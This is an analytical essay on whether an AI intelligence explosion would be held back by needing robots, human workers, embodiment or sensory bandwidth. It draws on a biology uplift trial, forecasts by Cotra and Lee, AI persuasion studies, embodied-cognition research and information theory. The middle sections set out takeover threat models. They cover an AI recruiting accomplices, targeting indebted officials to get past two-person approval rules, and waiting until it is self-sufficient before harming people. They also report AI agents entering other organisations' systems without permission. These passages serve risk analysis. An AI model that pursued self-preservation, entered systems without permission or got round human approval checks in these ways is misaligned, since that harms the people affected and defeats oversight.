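The trial had too few successes to show that the LLMs were useless, since it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a harmful effect) to 2.62. A larger share of the LLM group got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. So the advice probably helped people start and make progress, but seldom enabled them to finish.

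Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Besides correct answers, bench work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words, such as how to hold a bottle and where to put the lid to keep cells free of contamination. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any LLM, perhaps because a video shows the movements. The LLMs also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals.

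The trial differed considerably from what Forethought has in mind. Participants asked for help only when they thought they needed it, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph. An AI watching through a head camera could correct mistakes the worker hadn't noticed. Models have also improved since 2025, and an AI wouldn't have to rely on novices if it could instruct technicians with years of experience growing cells.

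But skilled technicians usually have an employer who must agree to the experiment, and if it involves patients, an ethics committee must agree too. Somebody also has to pay. Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and disposable materials, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. Testing a million ideas would therefore be very expensive. If the work were spread over a thousand laboratories, the results might also disagree for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Ginkgo had trouble getting the same mixture to behave consistently even within a single plate.

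People may also refuse to work under AI direction. Some workers would welcome an earpiece that stopped them from making expensive mistakes, but others would hate having a machine watch their hands all day, and a union could strike over the cameras. Forethought accepts that the pace of AI-directed labour would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

These obstacles could cause years of delay, but unlike the delay in Heylighen's argument, it would depend much more on politics than on how long it takes to manufacture a robot hand. An employer can change its mind in an afternoon, and many of the people who now withhold permission might grant it during a war or a race between companies.

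### When AI could do without people

An AI could use many human hands long before it could manage without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses that later stage with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that could keep running and increase their numbers if every human died. They would have to repair their power stations, mine quartz and turn it into new chips.

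Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their "brains" are poor, and she expects AI companies to fix that. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, since they lack sensitive hands and need repairs too often. He cites the company Starship, whose small delivery robots already worked well when he saw them at a university six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not widespread, and he suspects that modest profits and maintenance costs are among the reasons.

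They also disagree about how hard it would be to replace workers' knowledge. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting prevents a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that AI companies will train their systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. She also expects future AI to be good enough at learning by trial and error to work out what it hasn't been taught.

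Lee's example shows how much knowledge is never written down, but in it all the workers disappear at once. If AI takes over their tasks gradually, the workers will still be there to correct it, and their corrections can become training data. The harder cases may be obscure suppliers far from the chip factory that make essential products but have too few jobs for anyone to bother automating. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots arriving soon.

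A weaker milestone matters more for the speed of an intelligence explosion. Cotra asks about an AI population that depends on a thousand people doing unskilled work, who wear head cameras and take directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society of willing human workers this way a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably, but he thinks it would take far more people, probably tens of millions. A mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and even where robots do 99 per cent of a job, a person may have to be nearby for the rest. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

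Tens of millions of workers is less than 1 per cent of humanity, and the people who run today's power stations and chip factories already come to work because they are paid. So even if Lee is right that AI will need people for fifty years, this may not slow an explosion much. His forecast is more reassuring about whether people could stop one. If AI depends on millions of workers, a general refusal to work would eventually shut it down, provided the workers recognised the danger in time and could agree on what to do.

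### Whether a catastrophe needs robots

Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency partly because she thinks an AI would need it to drive humanity extinct. If it killed the people who maintain its power supply, it would soon stop working too. An AI that wants to keep running therefore has a reason to wait until it can manage without them. That reason wouldn't stop an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or one that wrongly believes it can already manage alone. An AI could also do terrible damage while leaving enough people alive to maintain its power supply.

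An AI could do that damage through computer networks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission. An AI that gains access to a system can use whatever effectors the system controls, such as a bank's payments or a city's water pumps. The possible harm depends on what people have connected and whether someone can still operate the equipment by hand.

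An AI can also get people to act for it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, typically of about 14 minutes, with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain.

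The AI's advantage seems to have come from how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI needed only an ordinary chat window to gain more influence over people by sending them more information per minute.

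In the last of the four experiments, the AI tried to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

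Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from helping with a crime. The participants had also agreed to talk, while an AI looking for accomplices would first have to get their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many platforms check who their users are, which may keep a persuasive AI from reaching the people it wants. But the average participant is a poor guide to this danger, because someone recruiting accomplices can ignore everyone who says no. The experiments weren't designed to find out how many people would agree to do something dreadful. Some accomplices may not need persuading at all, since a courier paid to deliver a parcel doesn't usually ask what it is for.

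Accomplices also need to be competent. Hong's trial suggests that if an AI had recruited random volunteers for difficult biological work in mid-2025, most of their experiments would have failed. A trained biologist would have been more useful, but there are far fewer of them, and they are more likely to recognise what the work is for. How long this protection lasts depends on whether AI gets better at guiding unskilled people, whom the 2025 models helped only modestly, and on how much of the work automated laboratories will accept from a customer they have never met.

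The number of people an AI needs matters as much as their skill. Cotra says that once AI can get by with thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Rules that require two officials to approve a dangerous action, as in Luuk's model, help because one defector is not enough. If one official in a hundred would give in, both members of a randomly chosen pair would give in only one time in ten thousand. But an AI that could approach many pairs, or find out in advance which officials were in debt, would have much better odds.

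## Whether intelligence depends on having a body

An AI has to borrow people's eyes and hands only if it needs eyes and hands in the first place. The embodiment premise holds that it does, because intelligence above the human level requires rich interaction with the physical world. People who defend this premise may mean three different things:

- A mind needs a body to acquire intelligence, as a baby learns about solid objects by grabbing and dropping them.
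- A mind needs a body to use the intelligence it has.
- A mind needs a body to become more intelligent than people are.

Evidence about one of these claims often doesn't bear on the others. Stephen Hawking did most of his physics after motor neurone disease had begun to paralyse him, so he is a good counterexample to the claim that people need a working body to use their intelligence. But he could move normally as a child, so his case doesn't show whether he could have acquired that intelligence without a body. Machines may also differ from people on all three points.

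### Robots, kittens and hands

In the 1980s, a typical research robot used its camera to build an internal model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. This was slow, and the plan failed if someone moved a chair in the meantime. The roboticist Rodney Brooks connected sensing to action much more directly. His insect-like walking robots had simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that ran constantly without a central plan. Brooks called the result "intelligence without representation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) explains.

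In 1991 Brooks also argued that moving and sensing must be the hard part of intelligence, because evolution had spent most of its time on them, and that language and expert reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could move and sense well. But LLMs learned to write essays and prove theorems before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. Brooks seems to have been right that physical skill is hard, but wrong that abstract reasoning must come after it.

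In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), a founding work of embodied cognition, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that an organism's experience depends on its body and how it moves, and is not a passive record of a ready-made world. Some mental abilities therefore require particular features, such as eyes, hands or legs. Their most detailed example was colour. Most birds have four kinds of colour receptor and people usually have three, so a bird and a person looking at the same flower probably sort its colours differently. In *Being There* (1997), Andy Clark argued that minds exist mainly to get things done in real time, and that they save effort by using their surroundings, as a carpenter does when she lays out her tools in the order she will need them.

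These examples make it very plausible that human thinking depends on the body in many ways. According to the newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, critics object that the body only causes thoughts and isn't part of them. A mathematician needs oxygen to think, but oxygen isn't part of her proof. If the body is just one cause of a person's ideas, something else might cause the same ideas in a machine.

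A 1963 experiment suggests that acting on the world matters for learning. Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) cites the result that only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. But the passive kittens had lacked the ability to guide their movements by sight, and they behaved normally after two days of moving about freely. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that learning an abstract subject such as algebra requires movement.

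Tests on people give some idea of how much the body contributes to adult thinking. In one common test, people look at pictures of hands at various angles and say whether each is a left or a right hand. They take longer when their own hand would be hard to twist into the pictured position, which suggests that they imagine moving it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes the next step, testing people born without arms or hands, who should do badly if imagined movement is essential.

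The results are mixed. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* that people born with one hand made more errors on this test than two-handed people or people who had lost a hand. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without arms recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else, and concludes that imagined movement helps only when conditions are difficult. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with paralysis recognised expressions efficiently although they couldn't imitate them. All these tests are about bodies, where having a body ought to help most. Since people without hands can understand hand actions, it seems unlikely that anyone needs hands to understand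 abstract subjects such as prime numbers.

### People with very limited bodies

In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his 2003 reply to critics, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a shortage of input and output was unlikely to hold back progress towards human-level AI. The critic Ellen Jenkins had accused him of treating a computer's interaction with its environment as a trivial problem that cameras and robotic limbs would solve. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor deficits can develop normal mental faculties, especially if the deficits date from early in life. He noted that they do so with much less input than a computer could already get from high-resolution video and stereo sound.

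Bostrom names no cases, but doctors have studied some. Spinal muscular atrophy destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and children with type 1, a severe form, become weak within six months of birth and never learn to sit up unaided. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 such children, aged 3 to 11. Because the disease prevents clear speech and pointing, the examiner pointed to each possible answer and the child signalled yes or no, sometimes with just an eyebrow. Their median IQ on a test of visual patterns was 120; the average is 100. The two oldest scored 3 and 4 out of 64 for movement and couldn't speak, yet both had an IQ of 110.

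These results probably overstate the abilities of the group as a whole, because only 22 of the clinic's 74 patients were in the study, which excluded any child who couldn't signal yes and no. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine earlier studies, of which three found normal abilities, three above-average abilities and three impairments. In one of the last three, twelve children with type 1 matched pairs of pictures by looking at them. They fell behind healthy children as the tasks got harder, though they may have been less used to the eye-tracking equipment. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* reports two more children with impairments. It is hard to tell whether lack of movement or the illness itself causes such problems, since weak breathing can deprive the brain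 of oxygen.

Polido and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to testing whether movement is necessary. A researcher hid a toy under one of three cups on a table and then turned the tabletop halfway round. Twelve two-year-olds with a milder form of the disease that still prevents walking did as well as healthy children at finding the toy. They had apparently learned how objects keep their places in space without ever walking.

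A defender of the embodiment premise can reply that all these children have normal senses, and that their parents talk to them and move them about. So the studies suggest that a child can become intelligent with almost no effectors, but leave open whether a child could do so without sensors. Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, is the usual example of someone who became intelligent with limited senses. But Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that she could still touch, smell, taste and feel her own body. She also had a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense since birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think.

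This reply is correct, but it drops the word "rich" from the premise. A child who answers with an eyebrow has very little output, and Keller learned language through the narrow channel of her palm. The human evidence therefore suggests that intelligence needs some contact with the world, but not a lot. This evidence is weaker for machines, because a child is born with a brain that evolved in animals that saw, moved and ate, while a newly built AI has no such inheritance. An AI might need far more experience than Keller did to reach the same point. LLMs have made up for this with text, but they need vastly more words than any child hears.

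### Whether anything could think without senses

Chalmers takes up a more general question than in his reply to Heylighen: whether thought requires senses. Many critics of LLMs argue that a symbol such as "red" means something only to a system with a sensory connection to red things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If genuine thought requires senses and LLMs have none, then LLMs don't genuinely think.

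Chalmers argues against the claim that thought requires senses by describing "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never had senses and can't even form mental images. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna had already imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still know that he existed. Chalmers starts with a simpler case, a machine that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a machine seems conceivable, so he treats it as possible unless someone finds a reason it isn't.

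Chalmers then looks for such a reason in several theories of mind, including embodied and enactive ones. Each has a weak version, that *some* thinking depends on the body, action or the senses, and a strong version, that *all* thinking does. Only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers, and he finds them much less plausible. For example, the concept of redness may well depend on sight, but it is harder to explain how the concept of two would.

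A pure thinker would still miss a great deal. It couldn't fully grasp what red looks like or what dancing is. Chalmers thinks it arguably couldn't think about a particular person, such as Barack Obama, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him. Language would fix much of this. Most people know about Obama only from the news, but they can think about him because other people have met him and passed on his name. A machine that reads and writes could be connected to him in the same way. But its understanding of "red" would still be like that of a blind person who has learned the word from others.

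Chalmers concludes only that LLMs' lack of eyes and ears is a poor reason to deny that they think or understand, and adds that text might itself count as a kind of sense. This fairly modest conclusion removes one supposed barrier, but it rests on what we can conceive, which is little help in predicting what engineers can build. Chalmers also imagines a sceptic who says that a machine is merely "schminking", meaning that it does everything we expect of a thinker but lacks some hidden ingredient. If such a machine found a better training method, it would still have the method, so a forecaster may not need to settle whether it genuinely thinks.

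Chalmers also asks whether senses make a system better at tasks that don't obviously need them. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-4, one that could process images and one that couldn't, on exams such as those for law school. Their scores were usually equal or very close. For these exams, training on billions of written sentences seems to have made up for most of what images would have added. But one would expect sight to help least on written exams, so the results are weak evidence about tasks like cooking or surgery.

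### Colours, places and dates learned from text

Other researchers have looked inside text-trained models to see what they learn about things they have never sensed. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space where words the model treats as similar lie close together. Chalmers summarises studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who compared how colour words were arranged in a model trained on text and in one trained on images too. The arrangements had nearly the same shape, so if orange lay between red and yellow in one, it did in the other. The same was true of words for directions.

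In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave a text-trained model the names of places and historical figures. They similarly found that a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers could estimate a place's latitude and longitude, or roughly when a person had died. The formula worked even for names they hadn't used to derive it.

A list of memorised sentences wouldn't naturally have this structure, so these studies count against the view that LLMs learn only which words tend to follow which. They don't show whether a model experiences colour. A formula can also extract information that the model doesn't use when it answers a question.

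The more important limit for the embodiment premise is that the models learned their maps from sentences written by people who had seen oranges and visited Paris. If all of those people had put a village on the wrong side of a river, the models would put it there too, and more reading would not correct the mistake. The maps are good evidence that an AI can acquire a structured picture of the physical world without a body of its own, provided that others with bodies have described that world well.

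Chalmers also reports a result that Brooks might not have expected. Researchers can give a text-trained model brief extra training and adapt what it has learned for use in controlling a body. Training on text about kitchens, for example, evidently helps a machine work in one, although it may still make physical mistakes such as dropping plates.

### Proposals for embodied AI

Some AI researchers still think text alone will not be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals or surpasses people across diverse tasks. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires a body. They accept that computers have reached human level at many single abilities without one, but they think language leaves too much out. For example, whether someone can eat a certain banana depends on whose it is, whether it is made of wax, whether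 the person has an allergy and whether the meal has started. Even a rule about how ripe a banana should be comes from people who ate bananas of that colour and felt fine.

The banana example shows how much a sentence assumes, but someone could tell the machine that the banana is wax or send it a photograph. The machine needs facts about this particular banana, and one camera may provide them. Someone had to eat bananas to learn the rule about ripeness, but that doesn't show that the machine must eat them too.

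Tan and Jaiswal's second argument is that, without an agreed test for AGI, most careful researchers will probably remain unconvinced that an AI qualifies until it has controlled a robot successfully in the real world for a long time. That may be a sensible standard for general intelligence, since people use theirs for physical tasks such as crossing roads and cooking. But it makes the link between AGI and bodies partly a matter of definition. An AI that failed the test because it couldn't cook might still design better AI systems than any human can, which is all Good's loop requires.

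*A call for embodied AI* makes a more ambitious case, proposing machines that learn continuously from the results of their own actions, whereas an LLM learns mainly from a fixed collection of text. Acting should teach them about causes, because an agent learns more by pushing a glass and seeing it fall than by reading "glass" and "fall" in the same sentence. It should also teach them affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an object allows a creature to do, such as sit on a chair. The machines would also try to preserve themselves, and so learn to value the truth. *Glamour muscles* likewise lists active resistance to annihilation among the features of living things that make embodiment attractive. People who worry about losing control of AI would object to engineers deliberately adding that feature.

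Neither proposal gives much support to the idea that an explosion must wait for robots, because both define embodiment loosely. Tan and Jaiswal allow the environment to be virtual. *A call for embodied AI* gives the example of an intelligent router, which senses traffic in a communications network, acts on it and learns from the result. By that standard, an AI that runs experiments in a data centre may already be embodied. The paper also predicts that simulators will become the main training grounds for embodied AI, though Heylighen would regard an AI trained that way as still a brain in a vat.

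### Theorems, software and housework

Neither proposal has direct evidence that a machine needs a body to become more intelligent than people. The best available test compares fields that need no sensors with fields that do, and by late 2026 the difference was very large.

FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with slightly fewer problems, and Epoch said the test could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

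Software shows the same trend. METR tests AI models on tasks that mostly involve computers, and estimates how long a task each model can complete on half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it put the figure at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond that length. METR has since cut some of its estimates by up to 20 per cent, but that hardly affects the comparison.

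Progress on physical tasks has been much slower. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs control a simulated household robot through 50 chores, with partial credit for unfinished ones. The winning program in December 2025 scored 26 per cent. Because the robot was simulated, worn motors and faulty cameras can't explain the low score. The result is about a year old and programs have probably improved since, but no housework score had been comparable to those in mathematics. Similarly, in the trials of LLM advice to novices in biology, the novices improved greatly on computer-based tasks but little or not at all at the laboratory bench.

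This contrast counts against the embodiment premise as stated. In 14 months, a program with no body went from failing nearly all of a set of problems that defeat most mathematicians to solving nearly all of them. The contrast supports only the much less controversial claim that a machine needs physical experience to become good at physical tasks.

Another explanation for the gap doesn't involve bodies. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics and code, and a computer can check an answer in seconds, so an AI can practise millions of times. Hardly anyone has recorded how hard to press when wiping a table, and checking whether the table is clean takes a person or another camera. Studying AI's progress in a field such as history, which requires neither hands nor answers that can be checked automatically, would help to separate the two explanations. If AI improved at writing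 original history as slowly as at housework, that would suggest that the lack of checks matters more than the lack of a body.

### Going beyond what people have recorded

Heylighen attributes the success of LLMs to billions of people having acted on the world and written down what happened. This fits most of the evidence. It explains why a model that has never seen orange can place it correctly among other colors, and why a model trained on text about kitchens still performs poorly in one. It also preserves part of the embodiment premise, because the machine's intelligence would still have come from human bodies. But if this were the whole explanation, LLMs should not be able to get far beyond what people have recorded.

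AI systems don't seem to need a body to do mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a short, well-tested program checks every step of a proof. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not any human has ever thought of it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the title. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

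An AI that finds a new proof and has it checked has learned something that no person wrote down, without observing anything outside the computer. It can also check code by running it. If a program sorts a list correctly in half the time, the AI has confirmed an improvement that may not be in any textbook. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play in the same way, by playing games and learning from who won. All three examples contradict the claim that a mind can't exceed the human level without a body.

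People still supplied most of the mathematical questions. Mathematicians had decided over centuries which problems were interesting, and an AI that proved a million new theorems might produce very few that anyone wanted to read. An AI that relies on human taste also relies, in a sense, on human experience, and that taste may stop being useful as AI moves into areas where people have no experience. But this limit would come from a lack of mathematical judgement, which a robot arm wouldn't provide.

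Outside mathematics and software, an AI can still use reasoning to discover things people haven't recorded, but it can't always tell when it has succeeded. Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus wasn't following its predicted orbit, and in 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position on the first night they looked. Le Verrier later used similar reasoning to explain a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and predicted another planet, which was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist.

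## Whether information from the world must grow in proportion to intelligence

In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had led Le Verrier to predict Vulcan. The orbit's closest point to the Sun moves around the Sun faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree each century. Le Verrier had calculated nearly the same figure in 1859. Einstein derived it from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without assuming an extra planet. He had some things Le Verrier lacked, including a well-developed geometry of curved spaces, but his observations of Mercury weren't much better.

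This is some evidence against the bandwidth premise, which is that each gain in intelligence requires a proportional gain in bandwidth to the world. A single case can't refute the premise, which is about machines far more intelligent than Einstein. But information theory, the mathematics of measuring and sending information, can be used to calculate how much anyone could learn from a given set of observations.

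### Limits on learning

A channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a telephone wire or the nerve from an eye. Its capacity is the largest number of bits per second that it can carry almost without errors. For a channel with random noise, the capacity is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies it carries, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,100 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 31,000 bits per second. Cleverer engineers can get closer to that figure but can't exceed it without changing the line.

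In *Interface bound agents #3*, the blogger billjackson7 applies a similar limit to an AI that receives sound as a series of measurements. The AI can recover only frequencies up to *f*/2 from *f* measurements a second. One measurement a second is enough for very slow Morse code. Speech uses frequencies of roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, so the AI would need thousands of measurements a second to follow it, however intelligent it was.

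The data-processing inequality extends this to everything a computer does with a measurement. Let X be the true state of something, Y a sensor's reading of it, and Z an estimate that a computer makes from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If a camera takes a blurred photograph of a number plate, a program can bring out digits that are faintly present in the blur. It can also print a perfectly sharp plate, but any digit that left no trace in the photograph will be a guess.

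Singling out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂N bits of information. Suppose an engineer needs to find which of a cable's 1,048,576 one-metre lengths contains a break. That number is 2²⁰, so she needs 20 bits. Each test shows whether a signal from one end reaches a point she has chosen. Checking one metre at a time from that end would take about half a million tests on average, while always testing the middle of the part that could contain the break would take 20.

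The two methods use the same equipment, and each test gives the same kind of answer. But a test at the first metre provides only about 0.00002 bits, because its answer is almost certain in advance, while a test at the middle provides a full bit. Better reasoning has made the search about 26,000 times shorter with no increase in bandwidth. Better reasoning alone can't shorten it further, and an engineer a thousand times as clever would still need 20 of these tests.

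She could then improve the experiment by sending a pulse down the cable and timing its echo from the break, as engineers often do to find real cable faults. With a clock accurate to ten billionths of a second, one pulse can give all 20 bits. She could also use what she already knows. If ships' anchors cause nearly all such breaks, and ships anchor over only 8,192 metres of the cable, she needs about 13 bits.

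These limits set a ceiling on learning, but they don't imply that information must grow in proportion to intelligence. A reasoner far below the ceiling can improve a great deal using the same data. Even at the ceiling, each extra bit doubles the number of hypotheses a reasoner can tell apart, so 30 bits would locate a fault among a billion possibilities, a thousand times as many as 20 bits could handle. Information also accumulates when the sensors stay the same, so a machine that has had the same cameras for ten years can know more than it did after one.

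People who worry about an intelligence explosion care about what a system can work out and do. Nobody has an agreed unit for this, so it isn't clear what it would mean for information to grow in proportion to it. A defender of the premise could instead define intelligence as the number of independent facts a system knows about the world, which would make proportionality close to true by definition. But under that definition, a large telephone directory would be more intelligent than Newton.

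### Benthall's model of prediction

A weaker claim is that an AI would soon exhaust what it could gain by improving its own reasoning. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes this case against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom expresses the growth of intelligence as

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system puts in more effort and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall shows that if R rises in step with intelligence too, growth settles down to a steady amount per year. For example, suppose that intelligence starts at 1 and effort is 2I + 1. After ten years, intelligence reaches about 700 million if R stays at 1, but only about 20 if R is I + 1.

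Benthall then asks which case is more realistic for prediction, a skill that he thinks any intelligent system needs. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, one that revises its beliefs by the rule

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, the probability it gives to a hypothesis H before seeing the data D. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if H were true, and P(D) is how probable they were overall. The result, P(H|D), is the probability of H after seeing the data. Benthall finds four ways to improve such a reasoner:

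| Factor | How the system could improve | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Use better approximations to the rule | A perfect calculation |
| Speed | Find faster algorithms | The hardware |
| Prior | Start with more accurate beliefs | It has no intelligent way to do this without data |
| Data | Make more informative observations | No fixed limit, but it must interact with the world |

He concludes from this that a system can't improve its predictions much by rewriting its own code and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. He concedes that the argument isn't decisive, but suggests that people worried about AI should turn to policy on who can collect and store data.

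The table doesn't show how near any real system is to the limits it lists. No computer can apply Bayes's rule perfectly to a question such as what causes Alzheimer's disease, because there are too many hypotheses to calculate. Better approximations might therefore bring enormous gains. An AI could also test different starting assumptions on thousands of old problems and begin the next problem with the ones that would have worked best. Benthall would count this as learning from data, which is fair, but the AI would be learning from old data. His model supports Heylighen's view that a closed system's gains run out, but it doesn't show that each improvement needs new observations.

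### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks present scientists are extremely far below the ceiling. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), people on Earth receive a message at one bit per second. After about five hours they notice that it has begun to repeat approximately. When they divide it into groups of 32 bits, each group resembles both the next group and the one 512 places later. They guess that the message is a picture sent row by row, with four colour values for each point, but differences between the horizontal and vertical directions soon complicate that guess.

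They can work this out because the message is redundant, meaning some parts help to predict others. In most pictures, each point looks much like its neighbours. If the senders had compressed the picture perfectly, the bits would have looked random, and nobody could have recognised the format. So the number of bits in a message doesn't determine how much a stranger can learn from it.

In one passage Yudkowsky goes much further, claiming that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would already be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favour Newton's theory. The blogger titotal quotes the passage at the start of an essay that disputes it.

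Some arithmetic supports titotal's side. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. Three positions are just enough to calculate one acceleration, but not to check whether it stays constant. Over such a short fall, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by roughly one part in a billion, less than the width of an atom. P(D|H) in Bayes's rule is therefore practically the same for both theories, so the frames provide almost no information about which is right. A reasoner that prefers simple theories would choose Newton's, because it takes far fewer symbols to write.

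A bit of data helps to choose between theories of gravity only if the theories give it different probabilities. A defender of Yudkowsky might argue that three frames from a basic webcam are more than sufficient, because they contain about 22 million bits, while a program simulating general relativity could be only a few hundred lines long, perhaps 100,000 bits. But almost all of the bits in the frames record the colour of the apple, the lighting and the noise in the camera.

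Yudkowsky's claim is also weaker than it sounds. Before it sees the first frame, an ideal Bayesian reasoner already gives some probability to every hypothesis it can express, including general relativity. No real computer could go through all those hypotheses. A real machine would need a reason to pick general relativity out from the other theories that fit a falling apple, and the apple alone doesn't seem to provide one.

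History is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In another essay, *Einstein's Speed*, he imagines an Earth where physicists kept patching an older theory with correction factors and reached Einstein's equations only after many more experiments. Those physicists would insist that nobody could have found the equations from Mercury's orbit alone, because too many other theories fitted it. Einstein needed very little new data, though, as with special relativity, he relied on observations that other people had already made.

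In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the same case to argue that LLMs, unlike Einstein, have no mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain what one has seen. He accepts that LLMs are good at finding patterns in data and are rapidly mastering formal proof. But when data are scarce, he argues, compressing them can't explain how anyone reaches a theory like general relativity. He may be right about present systems. If so, they need a better way to invent hypotheses, which researchers might find without giving them more bandwidth.

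### How much people and language models take in

People also seem to use very little of the information they receive. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour amounts to about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for instance, produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English letters are largely predictable from context. The senses pick up about a billion bits per second, mostly through the eyes, which discard most of what they receive before sending the rest to the brain.

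If people take in a billion bits per second and act at 10, a lack of input probably doesn't limit them most of the time. They still need far more than 10 bits per second of input, partly because they can't know in advance which bits will matter. A driver ignores nearly everything along a road, but she has to see all of it to notice a child who runs out between parked cars.

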